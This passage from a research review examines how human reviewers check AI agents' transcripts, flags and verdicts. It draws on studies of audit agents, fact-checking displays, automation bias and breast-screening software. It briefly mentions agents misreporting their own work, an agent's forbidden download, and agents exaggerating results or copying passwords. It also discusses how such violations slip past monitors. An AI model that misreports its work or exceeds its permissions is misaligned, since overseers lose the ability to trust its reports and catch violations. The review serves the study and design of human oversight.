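- **Specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a family buying museum passes did not want to bring guests.

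Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, and could open the original trace whenever they wanted.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | All answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the differences between displays may partly reflect task difficulty. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages people to judge the process, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. However, when participants saw only requirements and assumptions, some lost track of what the agent had done and went back to the original trace.

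### Faster checking with the final interface

The final interface therefore showed the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant passage and screenshot, with the important parts highlighted.

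Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely in both conditions. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from averages reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

| | Original trace | Final interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
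| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The researchers describe the size of these differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary:

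*g* = *J* × (average with final interface − average with original trace) / standard deviation

*J* is a correction factor slightly below 1, used because small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. Participants recognised wrong answers 41 seconds faster with the final interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives −0.67, and multiplying by *J* gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. So the reduction in time was medium, the effect on accuracy was very small at 0.18, and the rise in confidence when participants missed an error was large at 0.85.

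None of these estimates is precise. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats the 22 missed errors as independent even though they came from at most twelve people.

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants would otherwise have rejected. Recall was 54% with both interfaces, so this study gives no sign that the interface helped people catch more errors, though a larger study might find a difference.

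People may have become more confident because the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick, which could make the mistake more convincing than it was in the original trace. One participant said that the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, and concluded that the results were correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence, but they can't confirm this from the experiment because the interface differed from the original trace in many other ways.

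### Confidence when reviewers miss errors

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found equally misplaced confidence among people supervising a coding agent. The evidence is indirect, because participants checked finished code rather than a long transcript. Thirty-six people used the agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks, the code passed the automated checks but missed one requirement. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

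Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had caught the defect. Halfway through the study, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, but the participants' confidence was no better calibrated afterwards.

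Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person, since someone who generally gave high ratings did not necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones. Participants also took longer when they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes) than when they missed it (5.8 minutes), although they may have spent part of the extra time fixing it.

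Organisations therefore can't safely reserve second readings for transcripts where the first reviewer feels unsure. Under that policy, most of the missed defects in this study would never have had a second reading. A better reason to reread a transcript is that the reviewer reports checking it less thoroughly than usual.

### Why the audit agent and the new display had different results

The comparison groups could account for much of the difference. Microsoft's participants always had the full trace, the screenshots and the web. Many redid the task themselves, which the researchers think may have made accuracy similar in the two conditions. The reviewers without DiscoveryAgent's audit agent had a large codebase, no record of the research and no AI tools, so almost any useful help could have produced a bigger gain there.

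The audit agent could compare a claim in the paper with the underlying record and flag a contradiction, whereas Microsoft's display organised the record and left people to find the errors. The display's nearest equivalent to a flag was a red cross or question mark on a requirement, and a mistake in the account given by the agent under review could make a green tick appear instead.

Where the errors came from may matter even more. Queen and colleagues planted errors in the paper after the research was finished, so the original record still contained the correct information. In the Microsoft study, the agent made the mistakes itself and its account of the work often included them, so an audit agent that trusted the account could make them too. The forbidden download shows that an audit agent can find real misconduct when the record shows what happened, but the test with planted errors doesn't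 measure how well it would do when an agent has misunderstood or misreported its own work.

A third study had a result between the two. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a layered summary that marks which of an agent's plans and actions succeeded or failed. Twelve developers examined runs by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents work together. In 20 minutes, they identified an average of 3.67 failures with the summary and 2.25 with an ordinary log. They knew from the start that the final answer was wrong, so a reassuring display was less dangerous than it would be for reviewers who had to decide whether a run had failed.

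Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true failures, so some of the additional failures developers identified may have been mistakes. With the summary, all three developers who examined a case agreed on 58% of the failures identified, compared with 20% using the log. The higher agreement could mean that they were more accurate or that they all followed the same marks, as Tufano and colleagues suspected of developers who started from ChatGPT's comments. Average confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5, but without a list of true failures, nobody can tell whether the rise was justified.

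Queen and colleagues report no confidence ratings for their reviewers. A reviewer who had spent an hour with a knowledgeable assistant and written down eight findings might well believe they had caught most of the paper's errors, but on average reviewers missed nine out of ten of the planted errors.

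## What a flag should show the reviewer, tested in fact-checking

Microsoft's final interface differed from the original trace in so many ways that its designers could not tell whether the green ticks had caused the false confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of a similar display, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed different groups of people different parts of one AI assistant's work and compared how well the groups judged the same cases.

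The evidence is indirect because raters fact-checked single sentences given to them and did not have to find them in a long transcript. The results therefore help show whether people accept wrong flags and reject right ones. They provide little evidence on how reviewers handle violations the model never marked, which studies of breast-screening software measure better.

### The sentences and the assistant

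The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The raters in the experiments were online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google DeepMind had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into its factual claims, searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each one, and selected short quotations as evidence. A program confirmed that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The assistant then explained its reasoning on each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence, counting the sentence as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

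To measure how sure the assistant was, Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence. They discarded runs in the wrong format, which left about 33, and took the majority verdict. The confidence score was the share of those runs that agreed with the majority:

confidence = runs that gave the majority verdict / all usable runs

If the assistant rates a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 runs and inaccurate in 13, the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence score of 0.61. The score cannot fall below 0.5, because there are only two verdicts. The assistant was right more often when more of its runs agreed, so the score was a fairly good guide to whether a verdict was correct.

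### Sending uncertain cases to people

On the full set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time.

The researchers therefore let the assistant decide the other 1,638 sentences and gave these 280 to people. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The gain was small because people decided only 15% of the sentences. The assistant was right on about 92% of the ones it kept, so

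overall accuracy ≈ 0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × people's accuracy on the 280

and each extra percentage point that people achieve adds only about 0.15 points to the total. The gain may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured it. A range of other thresholds also beat the assistant alone, however.

A company could sort flags in the same way and give reviewers only the doubtful ones. Running the model 50 times on a whole *IdeaTrail* transcript of average length would take about 4 million tokens. Repeating only the judgement on each flagged passage would take far fewer, but it would not measure uncertainty about passages the model had not flagged.

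Routing by confidence also leaves the assistant's confident mistakes uncorrected. By the figures above, it gave a wrong verdict on about 125 of the sentences that no rater saw. In transcript review, such mistakes would include violations that the model confidently passed as clean, so an organisation that routes by confidence also needs to have people check some of the cases it would normally not send them.

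### Ten displays of the same work

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They divided raters into ten groups, with about 72 people in each. One group worked without help. The others saw:

- the search results alone;
- the search results and the selected evidence;
- one of six combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence, ranging from the bare verdict to the assistant's full output;
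- a "debate", in which one full output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

The table gives individual raters' accuracy for five of the groups. The figure of about 45% is calculated from the others in its row.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
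| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The only display that clearly raised overall accuracy showed the evidence without the assistant's reasoning or verdict. It raised accuracy when the hidden verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the assistant may often have found useful pages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

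Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdict together helped most when the assistant was right and hurt accuracy most when it was wrong, even though the researchers had repeatedly warned raters that it could be mistaken. Adding the confidence score to both gave similar results. A verdict alone did not clearly reduce accuracy, but a verdict with a confidence score did.

The finding that reasoning with verdicts does harm is statistically stronger (p < 0.001) than the finding that evidence helps (p = 0.023). With nine displays compared with the unassisted group, at least one could fairly easily reach p = 0.023 by chance.

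In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, unassisted raters were 67% accurate with the bonus, up from 61% without it. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

The debate avoided the harm but lost the benefit. Raters had twice as much text to read as in any other display and may have ignored it. The assistant also had not been trained to argue both sides.

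### When a verdict is worth showing

The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. If *q* is the share of its verdicts that are right, the table implies these average accuracies:

evidence only = 79.3*q* + 64.0(1 − *q*)

evidence, reasoning and verdicts = 86*q* + 45(1 − *q*)

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.74. On the 280 sentences, *q* was 0.605, so evidence alone did better. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident, but the assistant also beat every group of people on those sentences.

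For a queue of flags, *q* is the precision of the flagging model, which was only 8% in the example of 10,000 transcripts. The exact threshold probably would not apply there, because reviewers who kept seeing false flags would learn to distrust them. But the calculation suggests that persuasive explanations are most dangerous in queues where most flags are wrong.

Average accuracy also weights both kinds of error equally. Suppose the rates in the table applied to 100 right flags and 100 wrong ones. Reviewers who saw only evidence would confirm 79 of the right flags and 36 of the wrong ones. With reasoning and verdicts, they would confirm 86 and 55. An organisation looking for very harmful violations might accept 19 more false confirmations to gain seven true ones, especially if someone checked the confirmed flags again. One that disciplines staff or retrains a model based on the results probably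 would not.

### Practice removed the benefit

To measure the effect on the whole system, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the evidence display and took a majority vote on each sentence. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people decided the same 280 sentences.

Those two results came from different rounds. The researchers had opened the evidence round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters already had practice. In a later round, they tested practised raters with and without help at the same time.

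| Who decided the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The assistant | 87.7% |
| Unassisted raters, first round | 89.3% |
| Raters with evidence, middle round | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, unassisted | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with the full output | 88.9% |

Evidence barely helped practised raters, and the full output lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice may therefore account for part of the two-point gain that first seemed to come from evidence. The later round also had fewer votes per sentence, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

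Professional transcript reviewers will resemble the practised raters more than the beginners, so selected evidence may help them mainly by saving time. In the DeepMind study, every display made raters slower than those without assistance, but the unassisted raters had only one sentence to look up. A transcript reviewer without selected passages might have to read for hours.

### Reasons can replace reading

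Other experiments support showing people the source material, although most of them also showed a verdict. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking transcripts against a rule. In it, 95 people read a guideline on how tutors should praise students and judged whether tutors' replies followed it. GPT-4 supplied a label, sometimes with written reasoning and sometimes with the relevant words highlighted in the reply. The researchers arranged for one label in five to be wrong.

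On the replies that GPT-4 had mislabelled, professional tutors without AI help gave the wrong answer 52% of the time. The rate was 66% with the label alone, 75% with the label and reasoning, and 65% with the label and highlighting. Online workers were wrong 54% of the time without help and between 76% and 80% of the time with the label, whether alone or with reasoning or highlighting. The label alone therefore accounted for much of the increase in errors. Across both groups, adding reasoning increased errors further, but adding highlighting did not. The experiment did not test highlighting without a label, which would have been the closest match to DeepMind's evidence display.

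*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar contrast among people who checked AI-generated answers against a document. They worked faster with retrieved passages or model-written explanations than with the document alone, but the explanations made them rely more on the answers and notice fewer of the wrong ones. The paper recommends passages for simple checks but suggests that the whole document may give higher accuracy for complicated ones. A transcript reviewer should likewise be able to open the full record from any flag.

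This may be partly because people who get an explanation read less. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on news claims. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Among people who received no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% or 57% of those who received a written explanation, depending on its type.

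Reading less did not clearly lead to more mistakes. People accepted 36% of wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39% when an explanation justified the verdict and 32% when it described the system's uncertainty, but these differences could be due to chance. Warren and colleagues think that having the evidence close at hand helped people avoid mistakes. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. For transcript review, this favours showing the relevant messages beside the flag rather than giving only their numbers or a link.

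In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true. Participants concentrated on the evidence and largely ignored the AI system, so the researchers changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research. That suited an experiment about reliance on AI, but a company that wants independent judgement might ask reviewers "Did the agent break this rule?" instead of "Is this flag correct?"

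The choice of passages matters too. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people successfully verified 94% of claims when they could read sentences in order of usefulness and stop when satisfied, and 74% when they were given a fixed selection. Most of the gap came from people who could not decide, which suggests that the fixed selections often left out something they needed.

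In the invoice example, the email at message 63 looks like a violation until the reviewer reads the user's request in message 4. Showing the reviewer only message 63 would lead them towards a verdict of violation even if the display didn't state one. The flagging model would need to retrieve messages that might excuse the agent as well as those that incriminate it, much as DeepMind's assistant searched for evidence both for and against a claim.

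Even then, a flag can't be as neutral as DeepMind's evidence. Raters saw evidence for every sentence, so its presence didn't reveal the verdict, whereas a transcript flag appears only on passages the model classified as suspicious. A company could hide which passages were flagged by mixing unflagged ones into the queue, but reviewers would have more to read, and none of these experiments tested that. It could also ask reviewers for their judgement before showing them the model's.

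### Judging before seeing the verdict

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested that order with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing" because they are meant to make people think before they accept advice.

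When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with cognitive forcing, and 49% with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short delay. Across all the meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

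People who judge a case before seeing an AI's assessment can also abandon a correct judgement once they see that the AI disagrees. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people assessed defendants' guilt from witness statements. In one case, the supposed AI system's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34% at that step. A second experiment with 260 people and more cases again found almost no difference once both groups had seen the AI's errors.

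Of the 74 people in the first group, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt. The AI's disagreement seems to have made people unsure more often than it persuaded them. Software for transcript review should therefore save the reviewer's first answer and treat any later change as a disagreement to resolve. The saved answer is also free of the model's influence, which matters if the company later uses reviewers' labels to grade the model.

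Agudo and colleagues propose that another person should settle such disagreements. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure of this kind in *Beyond AI advice*, using more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, and the overall gain was 4.45 percentage points.

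The improvement came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People given the AI's correct advice in these cases took it only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. Tie-breaking did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People given the wrong advice rejected it 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected it only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

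Overall, the tie-break procedure gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong. If those averages held elsewhere, the procedure would be the better choice whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of cases in these datasets, but its accuracy would be below that threshold in a queue where most flags are false. The procedure also needed a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

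Asking reviewers for their own judgement first helps less when the model is clearly better than they are. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 doctors, compared doctors who consulted a version of GPT-4 from the start with doctors who wrote down their own assessment first. On difficult cases, the AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, which was not a significant difference. The AI-first group did score 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so being drawn towards its answer usually helped.

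Reviewers who judge first can still use a flagging model to find what they missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project to label what short texts reveal about their speakers, with more than 10,000 items. Annotators saw the language model's labels only after making their own, and the model still caught examples they had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian.

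The person can also influence the model. In the study by Everett and colleagues, doctors pasted their own answers into GPT-4 along with each case. GPT-4 had been instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the conversations suggested that its analysis sometimes drew on them. A review system that asks people to judge first should therefore generate and store its flags before the model receives anything the reviewer has written.

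## Breast-screening software and the cancers it does not mark

Unlike the fact-checking experiments, studies in simulated cockpits, breast screening and airport X-ray screening have measured how well people find targets that a machine missed. The researchers knew which targets the machine had failed to mark. These studies are indirect evidence about transcript review, because an X-ray image takes far less time to examine than a transcript.

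### Students in a simulated cockpit

The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from research on cockpit automation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. In 1999 they published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

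The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six occasions. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although their instruments contradicted those instructions.

The aid still raised the total score, from an average of 83.7 correct responses out of 100 without it to 88.7 with it, according to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students with the aid gained about eleven points where it worked properly, but lost about two by missing events it did not announce and about four by following its wrong instructions. Anyone who looked only at the total would have recommended the aid without noticing how much worse it made students at catching what it missed.

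In a second experiment, 144 students used the aid alone or in pairs. Some had training on the two kinds of error, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. The training reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but neither the training, the prompt nor a partner had a detectable effect on omission errors. This is probably because a trained person can check an instruction on the screen but still doesn't know where to look when the aid shows nothing.

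### Mammograms with a missing mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without one such product. The marks did not significantly change how many cancers the readers recalled for further tests. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to know what readers did when the software missed a cancer, but the trial included only about 16 such cases.

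The researchers therefore gave 20 of the trial's readers a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, by leaving the mammogram unmarked or marking only the wrong places. The readers recalled surprisingly few cancers, so the researchers showed the same cases without marks to 19 other readers.

| | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
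| Recalled: 10 cancers the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Recalled: 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Recalled: 9 cancers the software left blank | 21% | 46% |
| Recalled: all 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| Correctly cleared: 30 normal cases | 90% | 86% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers who had the software's marks recalled 33% of the cancers it left blank, and readers without the marks recalled 54%.

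Because the researchers added the second group afterwards, they could not assign readers at random. The readers with marks also recalled fewer correctly marked cancers and fewer normal cases, so they may have been less willing to recall anyone. The nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers could be due to chance, but even if it is real, it accounts for only part of the 25-point gap on unmarked ones. Patient Care Online's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* reports a similar but smaller effect in another study, in which radiologists found 37.4% of unmarked cancers without software and 30.1% with it. Their detection of marked cancers barely changed.

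Alberdi and colleagues give two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed an abnormality and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers some support for the second explanation. In one of its experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign lump when the software's mark was wrong, though the same laboratory has not always found this. The two explanations call for different remedies in transcript review. Making reviewers open every part of a transcript might help if they stop searching too early, but not if they read the crucial passage and dismiss it because it has no flag.

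The readers had some reason to trust a blank mammogram, meaning one on which the software had marked nothing. Each set of 60 cases in the original trial had only one or two blank cancers and between six and eleven blank normal cases. The new set had nine blank cancers and eighteen blank normal cases. Nobody told the readers that the software would now miss two-thirds of the cancers instead of about a third. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. A flagging model could also start to miss more when a company first uses it on a new kind of agent, and reviewers might not notice.

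The instructions told readers to examine the films before looking at the marks, but nothing enforced this. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports an experiment that did enforce it. Participants who had to search first missed more of the correctly marked cancers than those who saw the marks immediately (11% compared with 6%), but they missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. This supports showing the marks only after the reader has searched, at least where an organisation can afford it.

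### Radiologists given a wrong assessment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested a different kind of failure. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings, and showed them a rating for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

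| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no unaided condition, so it can't show how many of those ratings the radiologists would have got right on their own. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the percentages directly to clinical practice because the AI system was simulated.

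*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' ratings of brain scans with and without AI marks, and found that experience gave more protection. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false marks as unremarkable when they couldn't see the marks, but only 23% when they could. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions.

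Alberdi and colleagues studied cancers that the software failed to mark. In transcript review, missing marks affect *u*, the chance that a reviewer finds an unflagged violation. The other two studies tested whether people accept a wrong assessment or mark. In transcript review, that would mean confirming a false flag, or passing a violation because the model explicitly rated the transcript clean. A reviewer given a wrong assessment has something specific to check and, with enough expertise, may reject it. Expertise helps less with a missing mark if the reviewer never looks closely at the right place.

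The proposed safeguards are also better suited to wrong assessments than to missing ones. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) suggests showing how confident the AI is. But a confidence score on a flag gives the reviewer no information about unflagged passages, and in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, confidence scores did not stop people from following wrong verdicts.

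### More cancers found in a Swedish trial

Breast screening with AI can still find more cancers overall. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI calculated a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and it marked suspicious findings for them. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading.

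Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table's numbers of cancers found at screening are calculated from the other results.

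| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within the two years without AI, and some might never have been. Recall, the share of known cancers found at screening, rose largely because screening added cancers to the known total. The interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could have fallen or risen somewhat. The trial ruled out an increase of more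 than 20%, which was its main aim.

Neither the totals nor the higher recall show what happened to cancers that the AI system left unmarked. The team-recall formula explains how radiologists could miss more of those and still find more cancers overall:

change in team recall = *f* × gain on marked cancers − (1 − *f*) × loss on unmarked cancers

where *f* is the share of cancers that the software marks. Suppose the marks make radiologists miss an extra 25 percentage points of the unmarked cancers. If the software marks 90% of all cancers, a gain of about three points on the marked ones is enough to compensate. If it marks only a third, as in the set used by Alberdi and colleagues, the gain has to be 50 points.

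MASAI also had at least one radiologist read every examination, a safeguard few companies could afford for transcripts. Its results are most relevant to organisations that can have a person read every transcript and use the model to decide which ones need a second reviewer.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Rarity makes people miss a larger share of what they are searching for, even without a machine. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that an image contained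 no tool when tools were rare.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many of the misses are hasty responses, which people will correct if they have the chance. That explanation works less well for difficult searches, where letting people correct their answers has not removed the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention.

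People are also more likely to miss types of target that they rarely see. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a search game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. A transcript reviewer who often sees agents exaggerate their results might similarly overlook a rarer violation, such as an agent copying a password, even if violations as a whole are fairly common.

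Flagging can make the problem worse by removing the violations that are easiest for the model to find. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the model left 60 violating transcripts among 8,292 unflagged ones, so prevalence fell from 2% to 0.7%. If the low-prevalence effect also applies to text, reviewers who search the unflagged transcripts will miss more of the violations in them, even if they don't trust the model at all.

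### Artificial threats at airports

Many airports show their screeners artificial threats, partly to counter this effect. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When screeners press a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was artificial. If it was, they examine the scan again without the added image. Managers use the results to identify people who need more training.

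Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether these scores measure real skill. They analysed about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more artificial threats were also more likely to find the real items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the artificial threats, so the scores overstated how well they detected real ones.

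A score also needs enough tests behind it. Buser and colleagues measured its reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. If a score has reliability *r*, a score based on *k* times as many tests has a reliability of

*k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

With about 100 artificial threats per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, as long as the threats were hard enough. Doubling the number of threats raises the reliability to about 0.82, above the minimum of 0.8 that the researchers recommend for decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining. Over the four years, screeners found a growing share of the artificial threats, perhaps partly because they recognised old images, and the scores became less useful for distinguishing stronger screeners from weaker ones.

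If a company planted violations in 3% of its transcripts, a reviewer would have to read about 3,300 transcripts to encounter 100 planted violations. At four hours per transcript, that would take more than six years. Planted violations are therefore more practical for measuring a whole team's recall than for ranking reviewers, unless the company uses short excerpts or plants far more violations.

Hospitals can measure recall in a similar way. In a study reported in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal cases to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

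### Whether planted targets keep people alert

The airport study tested planted targets only as a measure of skill. Laboratory experiments have tested whether they also improve it, with mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

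In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the planted targets through the task instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the real displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and false alarms remained very rare.

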